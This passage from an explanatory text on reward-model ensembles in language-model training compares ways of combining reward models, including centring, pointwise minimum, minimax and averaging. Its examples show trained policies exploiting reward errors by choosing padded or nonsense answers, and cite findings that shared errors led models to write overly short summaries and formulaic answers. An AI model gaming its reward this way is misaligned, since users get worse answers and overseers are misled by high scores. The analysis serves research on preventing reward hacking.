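The second model scores the useful answer 3 points higher with or without the constant. But adding the constant makes the first model's score the lowest for both answers, so the rule switches to the padded one. If the constants are large compared with the differences between answers, the choice on each prompt depends on a single model, and the other models offer no protection. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, as it did with zero points in general.

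Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small training penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This pushes their midpoint towards zero. In the example, the first model's scores become −0.5 and 0.5, and the second's become 1.5 and −1.5. The useful answer then has the higher minimum, −0.5 compared with −1.5. Models that learn from individual labels, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this correction because the labels fix the zero point.

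Another option is to subtract each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference answer then acts like the status quo in the earlier examples, and the rule keeps whichever of the two answers, useful or padded, is the reference.

The reference vector $v$ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues has a similar role. In their example, one answer has features $(1,1)$ and the other $(1,0)$. Comparing the two reveals only the second weight, so the uncertainty about either answer's reward has no limit. Setting $v$ to the second answer's features and subtracting it from both leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, whose rewards depend only on the second weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

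A minimum over whole policies needs much less correction. The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so if prompt $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the constants change a policy's return under model $i$ by

$$\sum_x p(x)\, C_i(x),$$

which is the same for every policy. The designer then has to fix only one number for each model, not one for each model and prompt. The constants also tend to average out. If they are independent across 10,000 equally likely prompts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

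### When none of the models is right

Developers would be right to take the minimum over whole policies instead if one of the five reward models were correct. But each model is only an estimate, and the true reward function is probably not among them.

Suppose every prompt has a good answer, which all five models correctly score at 2, and a nonsense answer, whose true reward is 1. On each prompt, four models score the nonsense answer correctly and one gives it 10. Each model makes this mistake on a fifth of the prompts.

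| Policy | Return under each model | Return under the pointwise minimum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always nonsense | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |

The minimax policy always gives nonsense, because nonsense has a return of 2.8 under every model. This would be the correct choice if one of the models were right, since nonsense would then be worth 10 on a fifth of the prompts. The pointwise-minimum rule gives good answers and earns twice as much. As in the lava experiment, combining low rewards from different candidates makes up for the true reward function being missing from the list.

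Averaging the five scores fails here as well, because nonsense has an average score of 2.8 on every prompt. This is expected, because the minimax policy is close to the policy that maximises the average score when the models are equally good and there are many prompts. Suppose that, for a fixed policy, the five models have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each prompt. The lowest of five scores is then about $1.16\sigma$ below the true reward on average. Over $N$ equally likely prompts, the errors in each model's total largely cancel, so the lowest of the five returns is only about $1.16\sigma/\sqrt N$ too low. With 10,000 prompts this is about 1% of $\sigma$, so almost no pessimism remains. Maximising the average score led to overoptimization with noisy labels in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

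The same cancellation lowered the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/\sqrt d$. It was justified for the ellipsoid because the ellipsoid contains the true weights with high probability if the reward is linear and $\beta$ is large enough. There is no such guarantee for five trained networks. A developer who wants to take the minimum over whole policies therefore needs a larger set of candidates than a handful of reward models, and might otherwise be safer with the pointwise-minimum rule.

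### Errors that all the models share

Neither method helps when every model makes the same mistake. Write each learned reward function as

$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is model $i$'s own error. The minimum for each action and the minimum for the whole policy are then

$$m = r^* + b + \min_i e_i, \qquad W(\pi) = J(\pi, r^*) + J(\pi, b) + \min_i J(\pi, e_i).$$

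Moving the minimum changes only the last term. If all five models give 3 to a padded answer with a true reward of 0, and 2 to a useful answer with a true reward of 2, then the average, the pointwise minimum and the minimax policy all select the padded one. Better centring doesn't help either, because the difference between the two rewards is the same in every model.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in every task. Language models trained to be factual wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote too much. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The ensembles did not prevent these behaviors, even when their members had different pretraining, because all the members made similar errors.

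*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically for averages of reward models. Adding models brings the trained policy closer to the one that is best for the true reward, provided the models' errors are independent and have no systematic bias. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is best for the biased reward.

The two kinds of failure lead to different answers. Taking the minimum in the wrong place makes a policy overly cautious. The reward models disagree about many answers, so the policy favors dull ones that no model scores low. When the models share an error, they all give high scores to answers that people dislike, and the policy produces those answers. Disagreement among the models can't reveal a shared error, so finding one takes outside evidence, such as people's judgments of the highest-scoring answers. Coste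 and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on such judgments.
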